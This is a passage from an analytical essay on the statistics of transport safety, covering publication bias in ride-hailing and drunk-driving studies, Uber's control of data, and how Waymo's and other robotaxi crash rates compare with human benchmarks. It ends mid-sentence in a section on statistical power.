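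Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, go further and try to undo the distortion. They estimate how a study's chance of publication depends on its result, either from projects that systematically repeat published experiments or from a collection of studies on one question. With those probabilities, they can correct each published estimate. The corrected figure is the true effect for which the published estimate would be the median of all the estimates that get into print. If journals print only significant falls and the standard error is 2 points, the corrections are:

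| Published estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| −4.5% | −0.2% |
| −5.0% | −3.1% |
| −8.0% | −7.9% |

The correction shrinks a result most when it barely passes the significance threshold. On the same assumption, Anderson and Davis's estimate of a 6.1% fall in alcohol-related crashes, with a t-value of −3.6, would shrink only to about 6.0%. Greenwood and Wattal's estimate of a 3.6% fall in California, with a t-value of about −2.1, would shrink to roughly zero. This is a worst case, since journals have also published null results and increases. The true publication probabilities are unknown. A dozen studies are too few to estimate them well, and no one can repeat Uber's launch in the same cities.

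### Twelve studies of traffic deaths

Cairncross and colleagues also carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the estimates from many studies into an average. They screened about 2,600 articles and kept 56, of which 12 estimate the effect of ride-hailing on all traffic deaths. Each study's weight in the average is:

w = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

SE is the study's standard error, and τ² is the variance of the true effect across studies. When τ is large, a study's precision has little effect on its weight. If τ is 8 points, a study with a standard error of 1 point gets only 1.4 times the weight of one with a standard error of 5 points. If the true effect were the same in every study, it would get 25 times the weight.

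| Studies | Number | Average effect on traffic deaths | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 12 | −5.4% | −11.4% to +0.6% |
| United States | 6 | +0.4% | −2.4% to +3.2% |

The gap comes from the foreign studies. Flor and colleagues wrote two of them, both on Madrid over the same years, and in each they estimated a fall of more than 20% in deaths and serious injuries combined. The average therefore includes nearly the same evidence twice. The American studies also overlap, because most use the same federal crash records. The formula treats them as independent, which probably makes the American interval too narrow.

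An average near zero does not settle the American dispute. If trip counts reveal a benefit that launch dates are too crude to detect, averaging Anderson and Davis's trip-count estimate with the launch-date studies hides that benefit. But if riders' choices bias the trip-count estimate, including it makes the average too favourable.

The meta-analysis also leaves out papers that estimate only alcohol-related deaths, which are the deaths Uber says it prevents. According to Newswise's *Ridehailing services can reduce impaired drivers on the road*, Christopher Morrison reviewed 20 studies, six of them unpublished, and 17 associated ride-hailing with less alcohol-impaired driving or fewer alcohol-involved crashes. If each study were equally likely to find a benefit or a harm, at least 17 of 20 would find a benefit about once in 800 tries. But the studies share data, so their results aren't independent,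 and selective publication could produce the same lopsided count. Counting studies also ignores the size of each effect, so it cannot show how many deaths ride-hailing prevents.

Cairncross and colleagues found little evidence of publication bias. Among the papers with usable standard errors, larger estimates did not tend to have larger standard errors. Extreme selection for significant results is also very unlikely, because about a third of all 56 papers, which also cover congestion and public transport, reported no significant main effect, and these were slightly more likely than the others to be in a peer-reviewed journal.

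For traffic deaths, though, one of their tests could not have found a bias. Of the 12 papers, seven have significant results and five do not. The only unpublished one is a master's thesis with a null result. If publication had nothing to do with results, the unpublished paper would be a null one 5 times in 12, so the p-value is 0.42. With only one of these 12 papers unpublished, it could not have been lower. The test also misses any study that a researcher abandoned before writing it up.

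### Choices inside a study

A similar distortion can arise within one paper, because researchers choose among many reasonable ways to analyse the same data. Suppose a researcher has five defensible regressions, each with a standard error of 2 points, and any two of the estimates have a correlation of 0.5. Reporting the most favourable of the five shifts the reported estimate by 1.6 points on average. Even with two regressions, the average shift is 0.8 points.

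This can happen without anyone cheating, because a researcher who gets a strange result may look for a mistake, change the model and stop once the result makes sense. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths, and Cairncross and colleagues suspect that it affects ride-hailing research. Of the papers they collected that found no significant average effect, 42% emphasised effects in subgroups, compared with 20% of the others, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.14). They point out that two of them wrote one of those papers. Brazil and Kirk's follow-up, which found an increase in the densest counties, is the only paper on deaths that fits the pattern.

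Researchers can show how their choices affect the results with a specification curve, which plots the estimates from every defensible combination of choices from lowest to highest. For ride-hailing, they might use counts or rates, one of three kinds of city trend, the launch of UberX or of the first service of any kind, samples with or without data from before 2008, and equal weights or weights by population. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 regressions. Cairncross and colleagues similarly varied a single choice, the comparison city, and plotted the estimates from pairing Vancouver with one other city at a time.

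If 40 of the 48 estimates in the specification curve are positive, the probability that ride-hailing adds deaths is not 40/48, because the regressions share data and some are worse than others. If half of them include a city trend that absorbs the effect of the service, those estimates will all be wrong for the same reason.

Another approach is to give many teams the same data and the same question. In the best-known example, which Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published in 2018, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant association and nine did not. The ride-hailing dispute is a less controlled version of this experiment. Several teams analysed federal crash records, and their main estimates for all traffic deaths range from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 3%. But they also used different years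 and different measures of Uber's presence, so analysts' choices are not the only reason for the spread.

### Correcting for the number of tests

Anderson and Davis allow for the many regressions in their paper by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the results that researchers accept as significant. To hold that share at q, they rank their m p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that satisfies:

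p_k ≤ (k / m) × q

They then accept that result and all those with smaller p-values. Each result's q-value is the lowest false discovery rate at which it would still pass. Their main estimate, one of 33 tests in the family, has a q-value of 0.003. It would also remain significant under a stricter correction that multiplies its p-value by 33, which gives about 0.01.

The family of 33 excludes the paper's eight launch-date estimates, none of which is significant. Including them would raise the q-values by no more than a quarter, so the omission hardly matters. No formula can correct for unreported regressions. We have only indirect evidence of whether the researchers picked a favourable result, but for alcohol-related crashes that evidence is reassuring. The headline coefficient is −0.043, while flatter distance weights would have given −0.047 and state-by-month constants −0.049, so the researchers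 did not choose the largest effect available.

Their estimate for all traffic deaths is harder to judge. They report it only from a model with state-by-month constants, which their headline estimate for alcohol-related deaths leaves out, so readers cannot see how much the constants change the result. Their placebo tests on the years before Uber use the model without those constants, so the tests do not check the exact regression behind the 4.0% fall.

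Preregistration would prevent much of this uncertainty. Researchers publish their choice of outcome, sample and regression before they see the results, so readers can tell planned tests from those added later. Preregistration is less convincing for old public records, because researchers can't prove that they hadn't already looked at them. Registering a plan to study future deaths avoids this problem. For example, a team could register a regression before a company enters a new group of cities.

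### Uber's money and Uber's data

Uber promotes the findings that suit it. WRVO reported that when Brazil and Kirk published their null result in 2016, Uber pointed instead to Greenwood and Wattal's study. According to ProMarket's *Relationships with Academics Is at the Center of the Uber Files Revelations* (2022), Uber's spokespeople criticised the methods of Barrios and colleagues' 2018 draft but offered no data to refute it. ProMarket has a stake in that argument because it belongs to the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, which issued the draft. Within weeks of Anderson and Davis's working paper, a campaign group for app-based drivers summarised its favourable results in *New Study Shows Rideshare Services Save Lives and Reduce Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (2021).

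Uber has also paid prominent academics in Europe and the United States for reports that could help its lobbying. Lawrence (2022) showed this in *Uber paid academics six-figure sums for research to feed to the media*, using the Uber Files. These are more than 124,000 internal documents that Mark MacGann, once Uber's chief lobbyist for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, leaked to the Guardian. Uber approached economists in France and Germany in 2014 and 2015, when the authorities there were cracking down on the service.

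The best-known recipient was Alan Krueger, who had chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Axios' *$100K got Uber research published in prestigious outlet* (2022) reports that Uber paid him $100,000 for a labour-market study published in 2016 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. The paper disclosed that Krueger had consulted for Uber while writing the first draft, but not how much Uber paid him. The payments in these accounts were for work on Uber's business and the labour market, not on drunk driving. They are a reason to check who funded a study of road deaths, but not evidence against any particular study.

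Anderson and Davis state that they received no money for their project and have no relevant financial relationships, but they depended on Uber for data. They helped decide what to request, and Uber's staff made the final decision about what to release. Barrios and colleagues asked for data on use and got none. The economist Luigi Zingales, quoted in ProMarket, asked whether it was a coincidence that studies with access to Uber's data tend to improve its image.

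A company can bias the evidence just by choosing when to share its data. Crash records are public, so Uber could have run a regression on its own trip counts before deciding whether to share them. If companies did this routinely and released data only when they found a statistically significant fall, the arithmetic would be the same as for a biased journal. With a true effect of −2% and a standard error of 2 points, outside researchers, even if all were honest and unpaid, would get data 17% of the time and find an average fall of 5%.

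There is no evidence that Uber screened the data in this way, and it had other reasons for caution, since exact trip counts are valuable to competitors. Anderson and Davis's data end in 2016. The suspicion would be easy to test if Uber gave its counts for 2017 to 2019 to several teams, including Barrios and colleagues, and promised to let them publish whatever they found.

Uber's critics are selective too. Movendi International, which campaigns against harm from alcohol, published a list of five studies that the American group Alcohol Justice says debunk the claim that ride-hailing prevents drunk-driving deaths. All five are unfavourable to Uber or Lyft. The list includes studies up to 2020 but omits Greenwood and Wattal's 2017 paper. It also cites Brazil and Kirk's follow-up as linking Uber to more traffic deaths overall, although they found no such link on average, and an increase only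 in the densest and most urban counties. Alcohol Justice has a stronger point about incentives, since companies have used the safety claim to argue for lighter regulation.

### When the company holds the denominator

Uber controlled only part of the evidence on whether ride-hailing reduces drunk-driving deaths. The government counted the deaths, and anyone could find out roughly when the service launched, so outsiders could study the question without Uber's help, though less precisely. Companies that deploy AI often control more of the evidence about their systems' effects.

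US robotaxi operators must report their crashes to the federal government, but not how many miles they drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, tried to calculate crash rates for 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS identified 159 crashes that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. Seventy of them involved other companies, including 50 at Cruise and 10 at Zoox, and IIHS could not calculate rates for those companies. Zoox's 10 crashes, for example, would be a far worse record than Waymo's if its cars had driven one million miles, but a far better one if they had driven 50 million.

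If companies disclose mileage only when it makes them look safe, the published record will make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose five operators have crash rates of 50%, 80%, 100%, 120% and 150% of the human rate. On average they are no safer than people. If only the first two publish their mileage, the visible average is 65%, and a reader could conclude that robotaxis prevent about a third of crashes, even though both published figures are correct. Other companies' silence likewise does not undermine Waymo's lower crash rate, but that rate is evidence about Waymo, not about robotaxis in general.

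A small operator may withhold its mileage because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful crash rate, so withholding doesn't prove a bad record either. But voluntary disclosure also lets a company choose when to stop. If an operator publishes its mileage for three good years and withholds it in a bad fourth, its published record will look better than its performance. A rule requiring every operator to report mileage along with crashes would stop companies from choosing whether to publish and when to stop. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that researchers and some members of Congress have complained about this reporting gap for years.

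Chatbots are even harder for outsiders to assess. No one keeps a complete count of injuries that involve a chatbot, and the developer holds the conversation records, so it may control the counts of both harms and uses. It can test a safeguard on several outcomes and announce only the one that improved. Outsiders can correct for the number of tests only if the developer tells them how many it ran.

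## Robotaxis: comparing crashes per mile with human drivers

Because Waymo publishes its mileage, outsiders can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. The usual measure is:

reduction = 1 − (fleet's crashes per million miles / human benchmark)

The human benchmark is the crash rate of people driving in the same area, which researchers calculate from police records and official traffic estimates.

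In its latest figures, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the benchmark rate | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
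| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |

The crash counts can be calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's counts but not for errors in the benchmark.

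Crash counts alone would mislead because the fleet is growing. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled while its rate per mile fell. But a cumulative rate can hide changes over time. Waymo's page gives an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. That leaves 46 in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The recent rate is therefore about half the early one, although the mix of cities also changed. If Waymo's driving had got worse instead, averaging in the better early miles would have hidden part of the decline.

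### One difference instead of two

A per-mile comparison sets a fleet's crash rate against that of other drivers over roughly the same period. It has no "before" measurement to subtract, so a permanent gap between the two groups, which difference-in-differences would cancel out, remains in the result. If Waymo drove only on streets where everyone crashes half as often, it would appear to halve crashes even if its software drove no better than a person.

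The reduction is a causal effect only if human drivers would have crashed at the benchmark rate on Waymo's miles. The benchmark must therefore have the same mix of streets, hours and weather as Waymo's miles, and use the same definition of a crash. The fleet must also not change other drivers' crash rates. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two other cars collide without touching it, the crash counts against human drivers and not against Waymo.

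Even then, the result applies only when software drives a mile that a person would otherwise have driven. The effect on a whole city also depends on how many miles the service adds.

Confounding is less of a threat here than in the ride-hailing dispute because the differences are so large. If the software had no benefit, Waymo's miles would have to be 5.6 times as safe for a human driver as the benchmark miles to produce the 82% reduction in injury crashes. A confounder that changed crash rates by 5% could reduce most of the ride-hailing estimates to zero, but it would barely affect this one.

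### What counts as a crash

Until June 2025, the federal rule for reporting automated-vehicle crashes, the Standing General Order, covered almost any physical contact. Human drivers typically have to report a crash to the police only if the damage exceeds about $1,000, and they often fail to report even those crashes. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Comparing all these reports with police records would therefore make Waymo look far more dangerous than it is.

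Waymo therefore compares outcomes that both sources record, such as injuries and airbag deployments. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a collision between a Waymo and a human-driven car adds only one vehicle to Waymo's total. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. With 1.9 as the benchmark, a fleet that was exactly as safe as human drivers would look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous.

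The figure for serious injuries may overstate the reduction, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Only three crashes are confirmed, and five more would lower the reduction from 95% to 86%.

### How the benchmark changes the result

Waymo uses an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises the human benchmark by 47%. Some correction is reasonable, since Waymo has to report every injury that anyone alleges. But the 32% is a national estimate, and underreporting may differ between cities. Without the correction, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries include no such correction,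 so those comparisons probably understate Waymo's advantage.

Leaving freeways out of the benchmark also helps Waymo, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The exclusion is fair as long as the fleet drives on city streets, as Waymo's mostly has, but the results provide little evidence about freeway driving.

The third adjustment is for where in each city the fleet drives. Using a method from Chen and colleagues, Waymo divides the map into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each by the fleet's share of miles there:

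benchmark = Σ (share of fleet's miles in cell g × human crash rate in cell g)

Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown, and drive three quarters of their miles in the suburbs. Their citywide rate is 3. If a robotaxi fleet drives three quarters of its miles downtown, the human benchmark should be 5. A fleet with 1 injury crash per million miles then has a rate 80% below the benchmark, but only 67% below the citywide rate.

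The method can't adjust for the time of day because the official mileage estimates are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo does an unusually large share of its driving then, the benchmark is too low and Waymo looks worse than it should.

Location matters most in San Francisco. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark there is about 4.6 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, the study behind IIHS's crash counts, calculated a rate of only 1.27 for the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and many suburbs. In Phoenix and Los Angeles the two benchmarks nearly agree. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts, so the choice has a large effect on the total:

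| Human benchmark for injury crashes | Waymo's reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Waymo's own | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 74% (70% to 77%) |
| Police-reported rates for whole urban areas, leaving out Atlanta | 53% (45% to 60%) |

The last row is a deliberately harsh test, yet more than half of the reduction remains. It compares every injury alleged in a Waymo crash with only those human crashes reported to the police, and it doesn't adjust for the differences between downtown San Francisco and its suburbs. It also uses human crash rates from 2021 to 2024, while Waymo's record runs to 2026.

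Waymo designed its method to follow the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, a list of recommendations for such comparisons. The 15 researchers who wrote it include several from Waymo and two of the three people who wrote the IIHS study. They recommend aligning crash definitions and driving conditions as closely as the data allow. They also recommend reporting crashes per mile, because miles per crash can mislead. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while the same increase from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by only a quarter.

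The checklist makes comparisons more consistent, but it can't supply missing data, such as human mileage by time of day. Because Waymo's researchers helped write both the checklist and the studies that follow it, independent checks are valuable. Waymo makes these easier by publishing its list of crashes and its mileage by area.

### The Insurance Institute's count

Teoh and colleagues instead addressed the reporting problem by reading the companies' descriptions of their crashes. They started with 977 incidents that operators of automated vehicles had reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed those that happened off public roads, were not crashes or involved a car under manual control, along with two that had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had not had expensive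 sensors and a well-known company's name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

Driverless Waymos had 64 of those crashes over 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

The judgement about what to count makes an enormous difference:

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
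|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All reports, however minor | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The last row is an unfair comparison, but anyone who divides Waymo's federal reports by its mileage will get a similar result. The researchers' judgements are subjective, but the federal files provide a rough check. Police involvement appears in the files for 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

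The human rate of 4.06 is an average across cities, weighted by human traffic. Los Angeles therefore gets 41% of the weight, although Waymo had driven only 10% of its miles there. Weighting by Waymo's miles instead gives a human rate of 3.84 and a reduction of 67%, so the choice of weights makes little difference.

The apparent exception in Austin is based on only two Waymo crashes in 555,000 miles. That is a rate of 3.60 crashes per million miles, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 13, compared with 3.48 for human drivers. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles in Austin, with an injury-crash rate 84% below its own benchmark.

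### Insurance claims and types of crash

Insurance claims don't depend on which crashes people report to the police. Di Lillo and colleagues, in a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, counted liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, gives the totals as nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. These rates are 88% and 92% below those for human drivers in the same areas, who would have had about 75 and 25 claims over the same distance. Because there were only two injury claims, the interval around the 92% reduction is wide, from roughly 71% to 99%.

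These reductions are larger than the 68% in the IIHS study, which makes sense if people mostly file claims against the driver they blame. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor to only 10 of its 64 crashes.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a separate study by the same researcher, compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. The comparison doesn't need mileage data, so it can include companies that withhold theirs. Jang used a language model to classify the companies' crash descriptions from 2021 to 2024, and compared driverless crashes with a national sample of police-reported ones. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of the national sample, depending on which crashes Jang included. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was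 0.19 to 0.56. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

The shares of crashes by type can't show whether a fleet is safer, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same shares. But Jang's results fit the rates that Waymo publishes. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where 404 were expected, a 96% reduction. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, where 169 were expected, a 48% reduction. Rear-end crashes may have fallen less because the software can avoid running red lights but has no control over whether the driver behind is paying attention.

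Teoh and colleagues found no sign that robotaxis get hit from behind more often, which is a worry because they might brake abruptly. Per mile, other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they did human drivers, although the confidence interval narrowly includes no difference.

Both Jang's study and the IIHS study rely on the companies' own descriptions of crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model identified this from the text in only seven. Jang therefore used the points of contact for the rear-end comparison. The descriptions may also have misled human readers who judged which vehicle contributed most to a crash.

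### Empty cars, new cars and sober drivers

Waymo's cars often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, and nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In Jang's comparison of crash types, someone was hurt in 14% of the more severe crashes with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with an occupied one and 66% of those with a human driver. Jang attributes about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes to empty cars.

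Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes are also down by 82%. That is good evidence that the software avoids crashes. But counting empty miles still makes the injury-crash rate too low as a measure of how safe a trip is. If half of the miles are empty, Waymo has about 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, which is 64% below the benchmark.

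Waymo's cars are also newer than most, so part of the benefit could come from the vehicle rather than the software. Di Lillo and colleagues tested this by comparing Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were nearly the same, at 86% for property damage claims and 90% for injury claims.

It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare Waymo with. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, distracted or reckless. Suppose drunk drivers account for 2% of miles and have 13 times the crash risk of sober ones. The average rate is then 1.24 times the sober rate, so Waymo's injury-crash rate, which is 82% below the average, would be 78% below the sober rate. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, since the average reflects how people actually drive and the sober rate reflects how well they could.

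A causal claim should compare robotaxis with whoever would have driven instead. For many passengers that is an Uber driver, but Waymo points out that no public data give crash rates for ride-hailing drivers across a range of outcomes. If ride-hailing drivers' injury-crash rate were half the benchmark, in line with Uber's figure for deaths, Waymo's reduction would be 64%.

Fatal crashes are still too rare for a useful comparison. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The difference would be statistically significant only if Waymo had been in at most one. Even if Waymo's true rate were half the human rate, it would have only about a 20% chance of being in so few. Waymo counts fatal crashes among its serious-injury crashes but does not publish a separate rate for them.

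It also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are a proxy outcome and depend on how accurately the company's simulation reproduces real crashes.

### Other cities and other companies

Waymo's injury-crash rate varies fairly little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The percentage reduction therefore depends heavily on the benchmark and ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. A city with safer human drivers would probably see a smaller reduction than the 82% average.

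An insurer has to set a price before a fleet has any record in a new city. Jang's model for this purpose uses Waymo's crashes in four metropolitan areas and combines each city's record with evidence from the others. It gives the city's own record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, because each city still has too few crashes to rely on alone. Every software update also changes the driving system, so even a long record in one city is imperfect evidence about the next release.

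Waymo's record also does not show that other companies' robotaxis are safe. In July 2026, Tesla told investors that its robotaxis, which first went into service in Austin, had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Waymo had driven about 700 times as far. On Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers have 2.32 airbag crashes per million miles, or about 0.9 in 380,000, so they would drive that distance without one about 41% of the time. If "notable" means a crash that deploys an airbag, Tesla's record is compatible with any rate up to about 9.7 per million miles, four times the human rate. There is no benchmark to compare the record with if "notable" means something else.

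*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter post from November, argues from federal reports that Tesla's robotaxi crashes were growing faster than its mileage. It makes the same argument about Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a person must supervise. But it notes that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of that system's miles in about a year. If city streets have three times as many crashes per mile as highways, this shift would raise the overall crash rate by 7% even if the software drove as well as before. The system's crash rate also measures the software and the supervising driver together, so it is weak evidence about how safely a Tesla drives with nobody at the wheel.

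## Would robotaxis show up in a city's death count?

Waymo's injury-crash rate per mile is 82% below the human benchmark. The effect on a whole city also depends on how far the cars drive empty, which trips they replace, how many new trips people take because of them, and what share of the city's driving they do. Robotaxis could therefore be far safer than human drivers without visibly changing the number of people who die on a city's roads.

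### Empty miles

California requires robotaxi companies to report their trips and mileage. Abdelhalim used these reports in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* to track Waymo from August 2023 to December 2025. Its cars drove 86.3 million miles over 13.8 million trips, with a passenger aboard for about 54% of the distance. Each trip therefore averaged about 3.4 miles with a passenger and 2.9 miles without one, while the car waited for a request or drove to the pick-up.

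The share of miles with a passenger was only 36% in the first month. It rose as the fleet grew but has stayed at 55–57% since mid-2025. Human ride-hailing drivers do about as badly, with estimates of empty driving above 40%. In *Why, Robot* (Smith, 2026), Abdelhalim says that Waymo has to send its cars out from depots, while Uber's drivers start from homes spread across the city.

David Zipper, a transport writer, told Smith that the empty miles seem to counteract the companies' safety claims. They do reduce the benefit. If an average human driver has 1 injury crash over some distance, Waymo has 0.18. To carry passengers that distance, its cars must drive 1/0.54 times as far:

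0.18 / 0.54 = 0.33

Per passenger mile, Waymo's crash rate is therefore 67% lower if the car it replaces never drives empty. If it replaces a ride-hailing car that is empty for 40% of its miles, the human crash rate per passenger mile rises by a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67, and Waymo's rate is 80% lower. Empty driving would cancel the whole benefit over a private car only if Waymo's cars carried passengers for 18% of their miles or less.

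### Which trips a robotaxi replaces

A robotaxi prevents crashes only if the trip it replaces was more dangerous. With the risk of an average human-driven mile set to 1:

| Without the robotaxi, the passenger would have | Risk per passenger mile without it | Risk with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven drunk | About 10 | 0.33 | −9.7 |
| Taken a ride-hailing car that is empty for 40% of its miles | 1.67 | 0.33 | −1.33 |
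| Driven their own car | 1 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| Taken the train | 0.1 | 0.33 | +0.23 |
| Stayed at home | 0 | 0.33 | +0.33 |

The figure for trains comes from the transport researcher Todd Litman, who, according to Streetsblog SF (2026), puts the death rate by car at roughly ten times the rate by public transport. His figure covers deaths, while Waymo's covers injury crashes, so the size of the increase in that row is only a guess. But it is fairly clear that switching from a train to a robotaxi adds risk for the passenger, even if the robotaxi is much safer than a human driver.

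On these figures, a robotaxi service reduces crashes if more than about a third of its passenger miles replace ordinary driving. Human-driven ride-hailing, at 1.67 per passenger mile, would add crashes even if every passenger would otherwise have driven their own car sober.

Companies usually assume that every robotaxi mile replaces a human one. Waymo (2026) estimated in March that its fleet, then driving over 4 million miles a week, was preventing about one serious-injury crash every 8 days. Its rate for those crashes was 92% below the benchmark, so human drivers would have had about 1.09 of them on the same miles in 8 days, and Waymo had 0.09. If only the miles with a passenger replaced human driving, the number prevented falls by half:

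0.54 × 1.09 − 0.09 = 0.50

That is one crash every 16 days. In the survey that the Becker Friedman Institute cites, only 39% of people said they would otherwise have travelled by car. If the same share of Waymo's passenger miles would have been travelled by car, and the other 61% would have carried no risk, Waymo prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight weeks. Nobody knows whether robotaxi passengers resemble the people in that survey, but the answer could change Waymo's estimate sevenfold even if its cars drive no differently.

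### Do people ride more once they have tried one?

*Beyond Automation*, by Shen, Liang and colleagues, tests whether robotaxis lead people to take more rides. In May 2022 a ride-hailing platform introduced robotaxis in one district of a large Chinese city, at about the price of an ordinary ride. Customers could request a robotaxi, a human driver or both. If they requested both, the platform's matching system assigned one or the other regardless of who the customer was.

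The study compares 5,813 people who got at least one robotaxi with 9,407 who asked for one but never got one. It uses difference-in-differences over the four months before and after the launch, with fixed effects for each person and week. People who got a robotaxi took 0.175 more rides a week than they otherwise would have, an increase of 23.2% (95% confidence interval 18% to 28%). For at least 41% of the extra rides, the customer had not asked for a robotaxi, so a human drove and Waymo's lower crash rate would not apply.

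The data cover only one platform, so some of the extra rides may have replaced rides on a competing platform and added no traffic. Shen and colleagues found an increase in the district even among customers who seemed to use no other platform, though they could not detect every rival service those customers might have used.

A more serious problem is that people who request more rides have more chances to get a robotaxi. If each request has a 10% chance, someone who makes two requests has a 19% chance of getting at least one robotaxi, and someone who makes 20 has an 88% chance. A person who started a new job in the district after the launch would probably have taken more rides there and ended up in the robotaxi group, even if robotaxis had no effect on how often people travel. Comparing trends before the launch cannot reveal this problem, because the extra rides come afterwards.

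The detailed results fit that explanation as well as they fit a real effect. Rides rose by 0.209 a week inside the district and fell by 0.033 outside it, as one would expect if some people had begun spending more time in the district. Comparing customers by whether their first request brought a robotaxi would avoid the problem, because later requests could not change a customer's group.

Even if the whole increase is real, new trips on that scale would reduce the safety benefit but not cancel it. A 23.2% increase means 19% of all rides are new. If 19% of robotaxi passenger miles were new and the rest replaced private car miles, 100 robotaxi miles would prevent 48 units of risk, compared with 67 if they all replaced private car miles.

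### How many deaths a study would need

Suppose robotaxis drive 1% of a city's miles, replace human driving mile for mile, and have a death rate 90% below the human one. Deaths in the city then fall by 0.9%. The simplest way to look for that fall is to count deaths over two equal periods, one before the robotaxis and one after. Chance typically moves a count of N deaths by about √N, so the number needed in each period is roughly:

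N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / r²

Here r is the proportional fall in deaths. Adding 0.84 to the usual 1.96 gives the study 80% power, so it would detect a real fall of this size four times in five. With r = 0.009, N is about 190,000, or nearly five years of road deaths in the United States. The study would need to count that many deaths before the robotaxis arrive and the same number afterwards.

Los Angeles shows what this means for one large city. People drive roughly 90 billion miles a year in its urban area. At the national rate of about 12 deaths per billion miles, that comes to around 1,100 deaths a year. Waymo's benchmark for the city, without the correction for unreported crashes, implies about 85,000 injury crashes a year. The true number is probably lower, since the benchmark leaves out freeways. If robotaxis have 90% fewer deaths and 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a study would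 need:

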